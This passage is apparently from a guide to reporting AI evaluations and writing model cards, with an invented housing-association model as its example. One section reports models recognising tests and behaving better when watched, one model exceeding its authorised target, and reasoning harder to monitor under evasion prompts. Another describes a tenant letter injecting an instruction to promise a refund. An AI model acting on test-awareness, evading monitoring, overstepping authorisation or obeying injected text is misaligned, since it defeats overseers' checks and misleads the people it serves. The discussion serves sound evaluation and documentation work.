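*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form with 27 questions about a benchmark, such as who made it, where its questions came from and who or what judges the answers. The benchmark's creators would fill in the form once, and developers could then link to it. The form does not record any model's score. The researchers, who work at Meta, completed it for three well-known benchmarks as examples.

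Dhar and colleagues focus on the model. Their EvalCard, about a page long, lists each score with its metric and prompting method, along with the languages tested, safety results and any outside risk assessments. The researchers filled in three cards, which was slow because they had to search papers and benchmark websites for missing metrics. A developer would already know the metrics and should need much less time. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether the cards help readers.

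*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) is a narrower and stricter standard. It sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons, and gives examples of good answers. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to grade reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to three developers' reports, all of which predate the standard.

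Batzner and colleagues use software to do most of the work. Every Eval Ever is their shared file format for test results, with few required fields and an optional second file for the answer to each question. Converters produce the file from the logs of three widely used evaluation programs. By 4 May 2026, the public collection held more than 200,000 results. None of the forms can show nearly as much use, but contributors copied many of the results from existing leaderboards and papers, so the total does not measure how many developers have adopted the format.

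*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) builds on that collection. Software assembles each card from existing records and flags what is missing, so developers have nothing new to fill in. Reuel and colleagues chose this approach because evaluators have rarely adopted forms and checklists that duplicate work they have already done. These cards are separate from Dhar and colleagues' similarly named EvalCards.

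NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the agency's draft guidance, AI 800-2, as a set of voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The draft does not include a form. According to the Princeton comment, it covers statistical uncertainty and suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each question as well as totals. It also describes releasing transcripts, the full record of what a model did, as an emerging practice. NIST took comments until 31 March 2026, and the International Network based much of its July guidance on the draft.

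| Standard | What it documents | Work for the developer | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Eval Factsheets* | A benchmark | None, if the benchmark's creators answer the 27 questions | Three examples by the researchers |
| *EvalCards* | One model's results | About a page | Three examples by the researchers |
| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | Chemical and biological tests | 28 criteria | Outsiders compared three reports with it |
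| *Every Eval Ever* | A test run | Little, if a converter exists | More than 200,000 results |
| *Evaluation Cards* | Benchmarks, runs and models together | None | A public site covering 5,816 models |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Good practice, with no form | Depends on the test | Basis for international guidance |

A small developer could combine two of them. A one-page table like an EvalCard is enough for most readers, and a file exported from the evaluation software gives researchers the remaining settings. If no converter exists, the developer can publish the configuration file and the result for each question.

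### What published tables supply

Dhar and colleagues compiled cards for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash (released in December 2024), Alibaba's Qwen3-4B (April 2025) and an earlier model in the Olmo family. The cards show how much information a determined reader can recover.

| Item | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-4B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability benchmarks | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| Scores with a metric | 0 | 5 | 9 |
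| Scores with a prompting method | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Languages tested | Not found | 63, worked out from the benchmarks | English |
| Safety results | None found | None found | One average over six datasets |

The Qwen card also shows how easily model versions get mixed up. Its title names Qwen3-4B-Base, the version before fine-tuning, but it lists 81.2% for strict instruction-following on IFEval. A model not trained to follow instructions is unlikely to score that high, so the researchers probably copied the fine-tuned model's results.

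Newer releases come with far more text, but their results are still hard to compare. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 model and system cards for *Model cards...collect 'em all?* and found that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words. Developers often tested different things, and when they reported the same benchmark, they sometimes used different versions, tools or settings.

Moonshot's 2026 Kimi K3 result is better documented than the Gemini 2.0 Flash table in several respects. It identifies the benchmark version, the harness and the effort level, and a footnote explains the rivals' scores. The Snorkel leaderboard adds a date and an interval to every row. The dates are probably model release dates rather than test dates, since both Gemini 3 Pro rows are dated 18 November 2025, the day Google released the model.

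The broadest figures come from Reuel and colleagues, who found that 96.5% of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, usually the temperature or the output limit. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outside evaluator, the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of these settings and the developers' 0.0%.

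That zero, like the zeros for intended use in the Hugging Face records, may come from how the data was collected. Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps to public reporting, but their figures are based on entries in a database, and someone who copies a score from a developer's table may leave out the footnote with the settings. Either way, developers would do better to put the settings in the table or a data file, where people and software will copy them along with the score.

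Disagreements between scores are hard to resolve when the evaluation settings are missing. In 94 of 181 cases where several organisations reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. That threshold does not account for sampling error, and on a 100-question test five points is only five answers. Some of the differences could therefore be noise, but without the settings nobody can tell whether noise or a different prompt caused them.

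### The housing team's evaluation entry

No well-known benchmark covers replies to tenants, so the team builds its own test from 200 letters that tenants sent in May 2026, after the team had exported its training data. It uses only one letter per tenant to avoid groups of related letters. The team's model and the unmodified base model each draft a reply to every letter. Two housing officers each grade all 400 drafts without knowing which model wrote them. At three minutes a draft, grading takes each officer 20 hours and is probably the most time-consuming part of preparing the document.

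The entry below again uses invented figures, with Wilson intervals for the single rates and a paired interval for the comparison.

| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Model | Tenant Letters 1.0, run on our own server from the released weights. |
| Test set | 200 letters in English from 200 tenants, chosen at random from those we received in May 2026. We cannot publish them. |
| Setup | One draft per letter, temperature 0.3, at most 600 tokens, no tools. The model saw the letter and the case notes. The full prompt is in the file "prompt.txt". |
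| Grading | A draft was acceptable if an officer could send it after changing only the wording. It failed if it promised a date that was not in the case notes, misstated the tenant's rights or missed the main question. The officers agreed on 178 of our model's 200 drafts, and a third officer decided the other 22. |
| Result | 156 of 200 drafts were acceptable, or 78% (95% interval 72% to 83%). The stricter officer accepted 75% and the more lenient one 81%. |
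| Most serious error | Seven drafts promised a date that was not in the case notes, or 3.5% (95% interval 1.7% to 7.0%). |
| Comparison | With the same prompt and settings, 128 of the base model's drafts were acceptable, or 64%. Only our model's draft was acceptable for 41 letters, and only the base model's for 13. Our model's lead is 14 points (95% interval 7 to 21). |
| Evaluator and date | Our own team ran the test on 8 June 2026. All three officers work for the association, and none of them helped to build the model. |
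| Data | A spreadsheet with both models' grades for each letter, without the text. |

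## Saying what the results do and do not show

A reader could draw the wrong conclusion from the housing team's evaluation entry even if every figure in it were correct. Test questions sometimes leak into the training data, answer keys contain mistakes, and developers may publish only the best of many results. Reporting exact settings and error bars does not solve these problems, but a developer can usually warn readers about them in a sentence or two.

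### Contamination

If a model saw the test questions or their answers in training, it can score well by recalling them, and its score will then overstate how well it handles new questions.

The standard check for contamination looks for text that appears in both the test and the training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) takes 50-character stretches of a test question, one starting at each word, and searches the training data for them. It labels the question clean if fewer than 20% of the stretches are found, dirty if at least 80% are, and suspicious in between. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which presents a training dataset, searches instead for runs of 13 words, after removing very common words and standard exam instructions that would cause false matches.

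Developers should check for overlap between training data and test questions even when they think the data is safe. The script behind *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) checked several sources but skipped a pool of logic problems, which the developers assumed was only for evaluation. In fact, 175 of the 450 logic questions shared a 13-word run with the training data. Removing those questions changed individual models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points.

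A search for shared text that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than one that finds a match. Such a search misses paraphrased questions, which still raise scores, according to research cited in *Excess Separability* (2026). *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) adds that training on extra examples with the same structure can make a score less trustworthy. The housing team has a more basic problem, because it cannot search its base model's training data at all.

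Without access to the training data, evaluators have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour. They can compare how well the model predicts the benchmark's questions in their published order and in shuffled orders, since a model that has never seen the file should predict them equally well in any order. This test misses questions that entered the training data one at a time or paraphrased. Behavioural tests in general have a poor record. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 audits reached the correct conclusion.

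Shihab and colleagues also show how to estimate what an audit could have missed. They use a quantity *e*, the absolute difference between the detector's average scores on seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation for the unseen ones. An audit of *m* questions with a 5% false-alarm rate has an 80% chance of detecting contamination when the share of seen questions is about 2.49/(*e*√*m*). With *e* at 0.5 and 400 questions, that share is 25%. If the model had seen only 40 of the 400, the audit would miss the contamination about three times in four. These figures are a rough guide because the formula proved unreliable for small audits, and the researchers got safer estimates by simulating the actual test.

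Another approach is to compare results on questions the developer could see with results on questions it could not. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI funded it and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, the hardest part. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 Epoch held back. Contamination would normally raise the score on the problems OpenAI had seen, so the result is reassuring. But the difference was not statistically significant, and the held-back problems may be easier, which would hide any benefit from having seen the others.

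Developers can also write new questions. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company was concerned that exposure to old vulnerabilities had affected the results, so it built a second version using vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Contamination may explain part of these drops, but the new vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit. Publishing both scores was the right choice, because a buyer who saw only the 100% would expect too much.

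Evaluators sometimes reword the questions and treat a drop in the score as a sign of memorisation. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) warns that the drop may partly reflect sensitivity to wording, since rewording can raise or lower scores. Finding no drop is also ambiguous. *CleanScore* (2026) reports its own null results as findings about wording, not as evidence that the models are free of contamination.

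The claim "We found no contamination" is therefore too strong. A developer could instead write, "We searched our fine-tuning data for 13-word runs from the test questions and removed two matches. The search cannot find paraphrases, and we could not search the base model's training data." The housing team's own test largely avoids the problem because its letters are newer than the training data.

### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

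A test has high construct validity if it measures the ability it is said to measure. A "reasoning" benchmark may partly test reading comprehension, or whether the model can put its answer in the required format.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well benchmark creators deal with this. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and used keywords to narrow them to 2,189. A language model screened out clearly irrelevant papers, which left 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

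| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of the ability or trait | 78.2% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Less than 10% |
| Questions taken only from readily available datasets | 12.3% |
| Evidence that the test measures what it claims to | 53.4% |
| Error estimates or statistical tests when comparing results | 16.0% |

Where definitions existed, the reviewers classed 47.8% of them as contested, including those of traits such as "harmlessness". Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area.

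The percentages are too uncertain to justify their decimal places. Most papers had one main reviewer, and on the 46 papers that the team reviewed twice, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference. But the figures for real-world tasks and statistical tests are so low that moderate errors would not change the conclusion.

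Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid as a test of that subject but not enough to support broad claims about logical reasoning. They also mention AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how a model handles awkward numbers.

Developers can avoid most overclaiming by describing the task instead of the ability. "The model solved 92% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K" is safer than "the model has strong reasoning skills". The housing team's entry already defines an "acceptable" draft, but the team should add that the test did not measure whether tenants understood the replies or whether the replies settled their complaints.

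### Questions with several defensible answers

Many tests measure whether a reply is helpful or toxic, and careful people may disagree about the answer. Developers often use a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's output. They validate the judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. Usually, they make each person choose one answer, then combine the choices into a single "correct" label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that this method can lead developers to choose the wrong judge.

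Suppose people rate 100 comments as toxic or not toxic. For 80 comments only one answer is defensible, and for the other 20 both are. When forced to choose, the people label all 20 "not toxic". Two judge models then rate the same comments:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the 80 clear comments | 75 | 80 |
| Agreement on the 20 disputed comments | 20 | 0 |
| Overall agreement | 95% | 80% |
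| Ratings that nobody could defend | 5 | 0 |

The usual method would select Judge A, although Judge B's ratings were all defensible. Judge B gave the other reasonable answer whenever there were two. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity and found that the usual method selected one that performed 34% worse than the model they would have chosen by allowing for several answers.

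They suggest letting people select every answer they consider reasonable. A developer can then report the disputed share separately, for example "10% clearly toxic, 20% disputed". In the housing team's test, both officers accepted 145 drafts and both rejected 33. They disagreed about the other 22, and the third officer accepted 11 of those. Publishing these counts would show readers how much of the 78% depends on one person's judgement.

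Judge models can also give the same reply different ratings. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), at least one in five of a judge's ratings differed from the rating it gave most often to the same reply. Averaging repeated ratings reduces this noise but cannot resolve a real disagreement between people.

### Wrong answer keys

A strong model may lose points because the answer key is wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested models on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. They initially thought GPT-6 Astra had made several mistakes, but when they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the solutions. After the corrections, all of Astra's disputed answers were right, and its final score was 49 out of 50. If, say,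 four of the errors had gone unnoticed, the same answers would have scored 90%.

Errors can be common even in carefully made tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 revision of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

If a developer checks the answer key only for questions a model failed, any corrections can only raise the model's score. The developer should also check a random sample of the questions it passed, because the model's answer and the key may contain the same mistake, especially if the model memorised the key. The developer should then rescore every model in the comparison with the corrected key. The report could say, "We rechecked the answers to all 30 questions the model failed and to 30 that it passed. We corrected two answers and rescored both models."

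### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. FrontierMath's Tier 4 went from very hard to saturated in 14 months. In July 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported a best score of 6.3%, or three of the 48 private problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 of 41.

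The totals differ because Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven in the June revision. The revision explains only part of the rise. Even if the 2025 model had deserved credit for all 12 corrected problems, it would have scored at most 37% on the new version. Epoch also changed the test conditions in November 2025 by letting each model use ten times as many tokens, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

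A score near the maximum shows that a model can solve this kind of problem, but not how much harder a problem it could solve. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a much harder test of 68 problems that no one had solved by August 2026. A pre-release version of Astra solved two of them, or 3%, and four other models solved none. The new test is too hard to rank the four models that scored zero.

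Epoch's announcement is a good example of how to qualify a result. It explains that each model had one attempt per problem, with a $300 budget, and had to write a proof that software could check, which is harder than solving the problem on paper. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five problems, at a cost of more than $220,000 across all attempts. Epoch reports these further attempts separately and leaves the score at 3%.

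For a saturated benchmark, a developer could write, "Several models now score above 95% on this test, so small differences between their scores mean little." If the developer also has a result on a harder test, it should report the two results together.

### Models that recognise a test

Recent system cards from several leading developers report that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested. The evidence is usually the model's written reasoning, which may describe a scenario as artificial or as a probable evaluation. Some models behave better when they suspect a test.

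Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters most for results about behaviour, such as honesty or staying within instructions. In one OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, better at recognising the test, or both, so readers need to know how often it suspected it was being tested.

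Counting the remarks about being tested in a model's reasoning gives only a minimum for how often it recognises a test, because it can do so without writing anything about it. The method may also become less dependable. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring.

A developer who has the count could write: "The model's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9 of 300 runs. The model may behave worse in real use than it did here." The housing team can reduce the risk by sending real letters through its normal software, so that the test looks like ordinary work.

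### Publishing only the best result

If a developer tests many versions of a model and publishes the highest score, that score tends to be too high, even if every test was fair. A dispute over Chatbot Arena shows how this can happen. Visitors to the site enter a request and vote for the better of two replies from anonymous models, and the organisers turn the votes into a ranking.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that developers could test several versions privately and publish a score only for the one they released. They identified 27 private versions from Meta before Llama 4's release, and ten from Google. To see how much luck could affect a score, they submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

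LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any developer could test private versions, under a policy public since March 2024. It attributed the gap between the two identical copies to ordinary noise, because their confidence intervals overlapped. It also calculated that testing 50 versions adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena planned to mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

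The gap between the identical copies was noise, as LMArena says, and that noise makes choosing the best result misleading. The copies' intervals were about 21 points either side, which implies a standard error of about 11. With independent errors of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score, on average, just over 20 points above its true level. More votes reduce the error, which probably explains much of the difference from LMArena's estimate. New votes also correct for luck, so the provisional label is a sensible remedy.

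A developer that chooses the version the site's voters like best gains an advantage that new votes will not remove, and what those voters like may differ from what other users need. The blogger Simon Willison complained that the operators' first replies did not address the incentive to submit dozens of versions and hide all but the best. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and LMArena was defending its own product.

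Small developers can make the same mistake without a leaderboard. If the housing team trained ten versions, tested them all on its 200 letters and reported the best score, that score would partly reflect luck. The team should use one set of letters to choose a version, then test only that version on another set. It could then write, "We trained ten versions and used 100 separate letters to choose this one. We then tested it once on the 200 letters." A developer that ran 14 benchmarks and shows six should list the other eight, or at least explain how it chose the six.

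### When no benchmark fits the task

Some developers have no suitable benchmark, like the one in the interview study whose model writes stories. They can use a general benchmark as a proxy, build a small test of their own, or ask experts to review some output using a fixed form. For the housing team, with invented costs for the proxy and the expert review, the options compare as follows:

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show | Cost |
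|---|---|---|---|
| General benchmark, such as IFEval | Whether fine-tuning weakened a general ability, such as following instructions | Whether the letters are correct | An hour of computing time |
| Purpose-built test with 200 letters | How often drafts are acceptable, and whether they are better than the base model's | The rate of very rare errors, or how the model would do for another landlord | About 40 hours of officers' time |
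| Three housing lawyers reviewing 30 drafts each | What kinds of error occur, why, and how serious they are | A precise error rate | About 23 hours of lawyers' time |

A proxy takes little work to run because someone else has written the questions and the scoring code. It supports a claim about the housing team's letters only if the team has evidence that models with better scores write better letters, and collecting that evidence would require grading letters anyway. A proxy is most useful for comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model. A large drop in the IFEval score after fine-tuning would be a warning even if the drafts looked good.

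A purpose-built test mainly takes people's time. Chandra and colleagues needed problems from more than 30 physicists, but running Astra on all 50 problems with web access cost only $116. The choice of questions limits the result, because the organisers mostly invited experts they knew and some areas of physics have few problems with easily checked answers. Chandra and colleagues credit models with accurate calculation, but note that research also involves deciding which questions to ask.

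Expert reviewers can notice errors that no one thought to count. A lawyer might see that a draft admits liability for damp, which is not one of the officers' three grounds for failing a draft. But even if none of the 30 drafts that one lawyer reads contains such an admission, the true rate could still be around one in ten. The experts should fill in the form separately before they discuss the drafts, so that the most confident reviewer does not decide for everyone.

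The methods work best together. The housing team could ask the lawyers first, turn the errors they find into clear criteria, and then count those errors in the 200 letters. A team that can use only one method should usually build the small test. A writer would learn more from a test of even 50 story prompts, in which readers choose between two versions without knowing which is which, than from a mathematics score.

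Developers who include a proxy should explain why. The housing team could write, "We know of no benchmark for letters to tenants. We include IFEval only to check whether fine-tuning weakened the model's ability to follow instructions."

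## Stating intended and out-of-scope uses

The housing team tested its model only on drafting replies to tenants' letters in English for an officer to check. Once the weights are public, other people will try the model on other jobs. The use section of a model card should state which jobs the test results apply to, which nobody has tried, and which the developer advises against.

### Why a general model has no obvious intended use

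A single-task model's inputs and outputs largely determine its intended and out-of-scope uses. Mitchell and colleagues suggest stating, for example, whether a plant recogniser covers the whole world or only the Pacific Northwest. They also give a sample exclusion, "for use on black-and-white images only", which refers people with colour images to a different classifier. Anyone can check a photograph against that rule before using the model.

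Some ambiguity remains even then. A smile detector built to sort holiday photos could also help an employer score job applicants for friendliness. The input and output would be the same, but mistakes would matter much more in hiring.

A language model accepts any text and can return any text, so its interface rules out almost no uses. The label "general-purpose assistant" describes what people can type into it but doesn't show whether anyone has tested it on a particular task. Developers can still write a short list that is accurate without covering every use if they name the uses they have tested and support, name a few they exclude, and state that everything else is untested.

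### Four meanings of "use"

A use section can answer four different questions. The housing team's answers here are invented, like its other details.

| Question | Where the answer comes from | Housing team's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did the developers design the model for? | Their plans and choice of training data | Drafting replies to tenants for officers to edit |
| What did they test? | The evaluation | One draft for each of 200 letters in English |
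| What do the licence and usage policy permit? | The legal text | Any use, because Apache 2.0 does not restrict use |
| What do people do with the model? | Logs, surveys and complaints | Officers also draft replies to tenants' solicitors |

The licence permits using the model to write replies to solicitors, but the team neither designed nor tested it for that use. The team also removed letters about legal disputes from the training data.

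Published documents often merge these questions. *Stronger Together* (2023) reproduces the card for BLOOM, a multilingual language model that the BigScience research project released in 2022. One section of the card covers both misuse and out-of-scope use, refers readers to the licence for restrictions, and lists legal and financial work as out of scope. A reader cannot tell from that list whether drafting a contract would breach the licence or just be unwise.

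"Out of scope" can also refer to flaws. *Building Trust* (2024) proposes a separate scope entry for known problems that the developer does not intend to fix, such as prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the material a model reads. For example, a tenant could hide an instruction in a letter telling the housing model to promise a rent refund. Reading tenants' letters is still an intended use of the model, even if the team does not plan to fix that flaw. A heading such as "Problems we do not plan to fix" would avoid confusing these flaws with out-of-scope uses.

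### Describing a use

*Building Trust* also points out that intended-use sections cover who will use a model and for what, but not how. A developer can fill that gap by stating, for each use, the user, the task, the input, the decision the output affects, and the check a person makes before anyone acts on the output.

| | Routine replies | Replies in Polish | Evictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Housing officer | Housing officer who reads Polish | Housing manager |
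| Task | Draft a reply | Draft a reply in Polish | Recommend whether to evict |
| Input | One letter in English and the case notes | One letter in Polish and the case notes | Rent record, complaints and case notes |
| Decision affected | What the association tells the tenant | What the association tells the tenant | Whether the tenant loses their home |
| Human check | The officer corrects every draft before sending it | The officer corrects every draft before sending it | The manager reads the recommendation |

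The human check needs its own row because people supervise the same task very differently in different products. Anthropic's Economic Index reports describe how people use its Claude models. In the June 2026 report, the median chat conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth (Anthropic, 2026). In Claude Code, where Claude works more independently, the median session that produced a blog post had a single human prompt. A card that lists only "writing articles" would not show this difference.

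### Sorting uses and giving reasons

A use is tested and supported if the evaluation matches all five details and the developer is prepared to answer questions about it and fix problems. If one detail changes, the use is plausible but untested, unless the developer has evidence that the change makes no difference. The Polish letters differ from the routine ones only in language, but just 0.8% of the staff letters in the training data and none of the test letters were in Polish. The team could move this use to another category if two officers who read Polish each graded 100 drafts, which would take each officer about five hours.

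Each out-of-scope use needs a stated reason, so that readers know what would have to change for the use to come into scope. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) found two reasons in existing model cards: the developer had not designed the model for the situation, or considered the stakes too high for AI. A bad test result is also a reason to exclude a use. The terms on which the developer obtained the training data can also rule out a use. For example, *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) warns against commercially deploying models derived from data that the developer could access only for research.

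The housing team's entry could read:

| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Intended users | Housing officers who know their landlord's policies and can see the case notes. |
| Tested and supported | Drafting a reply to one tenant's letter in English, for an officer to correct and send. In our test, 78% of drafts were acceptable. |
| Plausible but untested | Letters in Polish, letters to another landlord's tenants, and improving a draft that an officer wrote. Treat any use that we do not list as untested. |
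| Excluded: sending drafts unread | In our test, 22% of drafts were unacceptable and 3.5% promised a date that was not in the case notes. |
| Excluded: letters about legal disputes | We removed these from the training data. Ask a solicitor to write them. |
| Excluded: deciding or recommending evictions | We trained the model to write letters, not to weigh evidence, and have not tested its judgement. A mistake could cost a tenant their home, so more training data would not change our advice. |
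| Licence | Apache 2.0 permits all these uses. The exclusions are our advice, not licence terms. |
| Known use | In June 2026 our officers requested 900 drafts, including 40 replies to solicitors. We do not know how anyone else uses the model. |

The stated reasons show a landlord how the exclusions for legal disputes and eviction decisions differ. A landlord with a good collection of letters about legal disputes could fine-tune the model on them and run a new test, but no amount of extra data would make the team endorse using the model for eviction decisions.

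### Which published statements a reader could act on

Statements in published use sections vary widely in usefulness. BLOOM's card contains both good and bad examples. *Documenting Ethical Considerations* quotes a much vaguer exclusion for Falcon-180B, another open model, from 2023. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, discussed earlier with classifiers, have a narrow purpose. *What You Prompt is What You Get* (2026) includes a use section for a small chat application that describes footballers' skills.

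| Release | Statement | What a reader could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Evaluating or scoring people for employment, education or credit is out of scope | A bank can rule out using it for loan applications |
| BLOOM | Summarisation is a possible use, but "creating reliable summaries" is out of scope | Very little, since few people want unreliable summaries |
| Falcon-180B | Production use without "adequate assessment of risks and mitigation" is out of scope | Very little, since the statement does not define "adequate" |
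| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI recommends it for classifying content against a policy, not for chat | A moderation team can see that it fits, and a chatbot developer can look elsewhere |
| Football application | Professional scouting is out of scope because the data is old and, mainly, because the functions are limited | A club can see that newer data alone would not make it suitable |

The exclusions in BLOOM's model card are more useful when they name a decision, such as whether to give someone credit, than when they name a whole field. A letter about rent arrears, for example, might count as legal, financial or neither. The card also excludes any use with "material consequences on an individual's livelihood or wellbeing". This clearly covers evictions, but it might also cover a letter about a broken boiler in January.

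Other exclusions are too broad to be useful. One of the cards that Liang and colleagues examined excludes "any production use", commercial or not. A business cannot tell from that statement alone whether the model performs badly or its developer is just cautious. An exclusion is also more helpful if it includes a better alternative. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) includes a template in which developers are to suggest alternative models for excluded uses, as Mitchell and colleagues did for colour photographs.

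### What people actually use chatbots for

Developers who run an online service can compare the uses they intended with how people actually use it. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, starting in May 2024. Language models classified one message from each conversation, so no person read the messages. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI.

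Nearly 80% of use was for practical guidance, information, or writing. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Work messages still more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day, because total use grew quickly.

Details about how people use a model could change what its developer tests. About two-thirds of the writing messages asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise work on text the user supplied. The housing team tested only drafts written from scratch, so its entry lists improving an officer's draft as untested. A small percentage can also represent a lot of use. Messages about relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of the sample, which would be about 50 million messages a day at June 2025 volume.

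The June 2026 Economic Index report classifies the outputs people take away from conversations. Explanations were the most common, at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Email drafts made up 7% of work conversations. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, so a developer who samples conversations only during office hours would underestimate personal use.

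Anthropic (2026) let three outside groups study Claude conversations from April and May. One of them, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo, in over half of conversations. If the same is true of other chatbots, a card that excludes all high-stakes use excludes much of what people do, and they will probably ignore it. The lab also found that people directed the work themselves in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and usually adapted the output. An exclusion that names the decision and the missing check, such as "do not send drafts unread", is therefore probably more realistic than a ban on all high-stakes use.

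These figures do not transfer easily between products or groups of users. Programming accounted for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, but 33% of work-related Claude conversations in an earlier study. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the gap partly to different users and partly to the earlier study's focus on work. Their ChatGPT sample excluded business accounts, people under 18 and anyone who had opted out of sharing messages for training.

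Even samples of conversations with the same chatbot can show different uses. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, analysed 37,845 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, and classified most of them as work-related. Another study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), collected 202,590 conversations from volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. According to the study, its results describe the participants rather than their countries, and gig work affects the results on work use.

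Automated classification is another source of error. Anthropic found that some questions sorted WildChat conversations well but produced misleading categories for Claude conversations, which nobody could read to check. Usage data also cannot show that a model does a job well, even if many people use it for that job. A documenter can use the data to choose what to test and to notice when people use the model for purposes listed as out of scope.

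### Why developers of open-weight models lack this evidence

A downloaded model runs on the user's own computers, and any record of its use stays there. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that developers of such models often have no practical way to monitor what others do with them.

The developer can see a model's download counts and likes on Hugging Face, but can't tell from either how people use it. Wu and colleagues point out that downloads include automated retrievals. One company whose software fetches a model every night could add 30 downloads a month. In their sample, downloads and likes had a correlation of 0.36, so they were only loosely related even as measures of popularity.

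The developer can still ask users how they use the model, through a form linked from the model card, a survey of known users or a request for donated conversations. These would provide some evidence, though mostly from people willing to help. The housing team is in a better position than most because its officers use the model on its own server, where it can count requests by type, but it has no such records for other landlords.

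### Does naming a use create liability?

Some developers interviewed by Tang and colleagues preferred broad disclaimers because they feared that describing appropriate use would make them responsible for misuse. Their worry is understandable, because a customer could treat a stated use as a promise that the model is fit for it, and a list of dangers as proof that the developer foresaw them. Tang and colleagues add that open-source communities value unrestricted use, so a list of improper uses can seem out of place.

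Supporters of clear limits on use argue that people need them to choose a model and use it safely. Chae and colleagues think that a usage policy can establish shared expectations even if it can't be enforced in court, and that hosting sites could remove models repeatedly linked to misuse. Tang and colleagues observe that blanket disclaimers pass responsibility to the next company in the chain, which may know even less about the model.

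In the EU, a company may be liable for harm its model causes even if it never stated the model's intended uses. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, and companies cannot use a contract to escape liability to people the product injures. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so a hobbyist faces less legal risk than a company.

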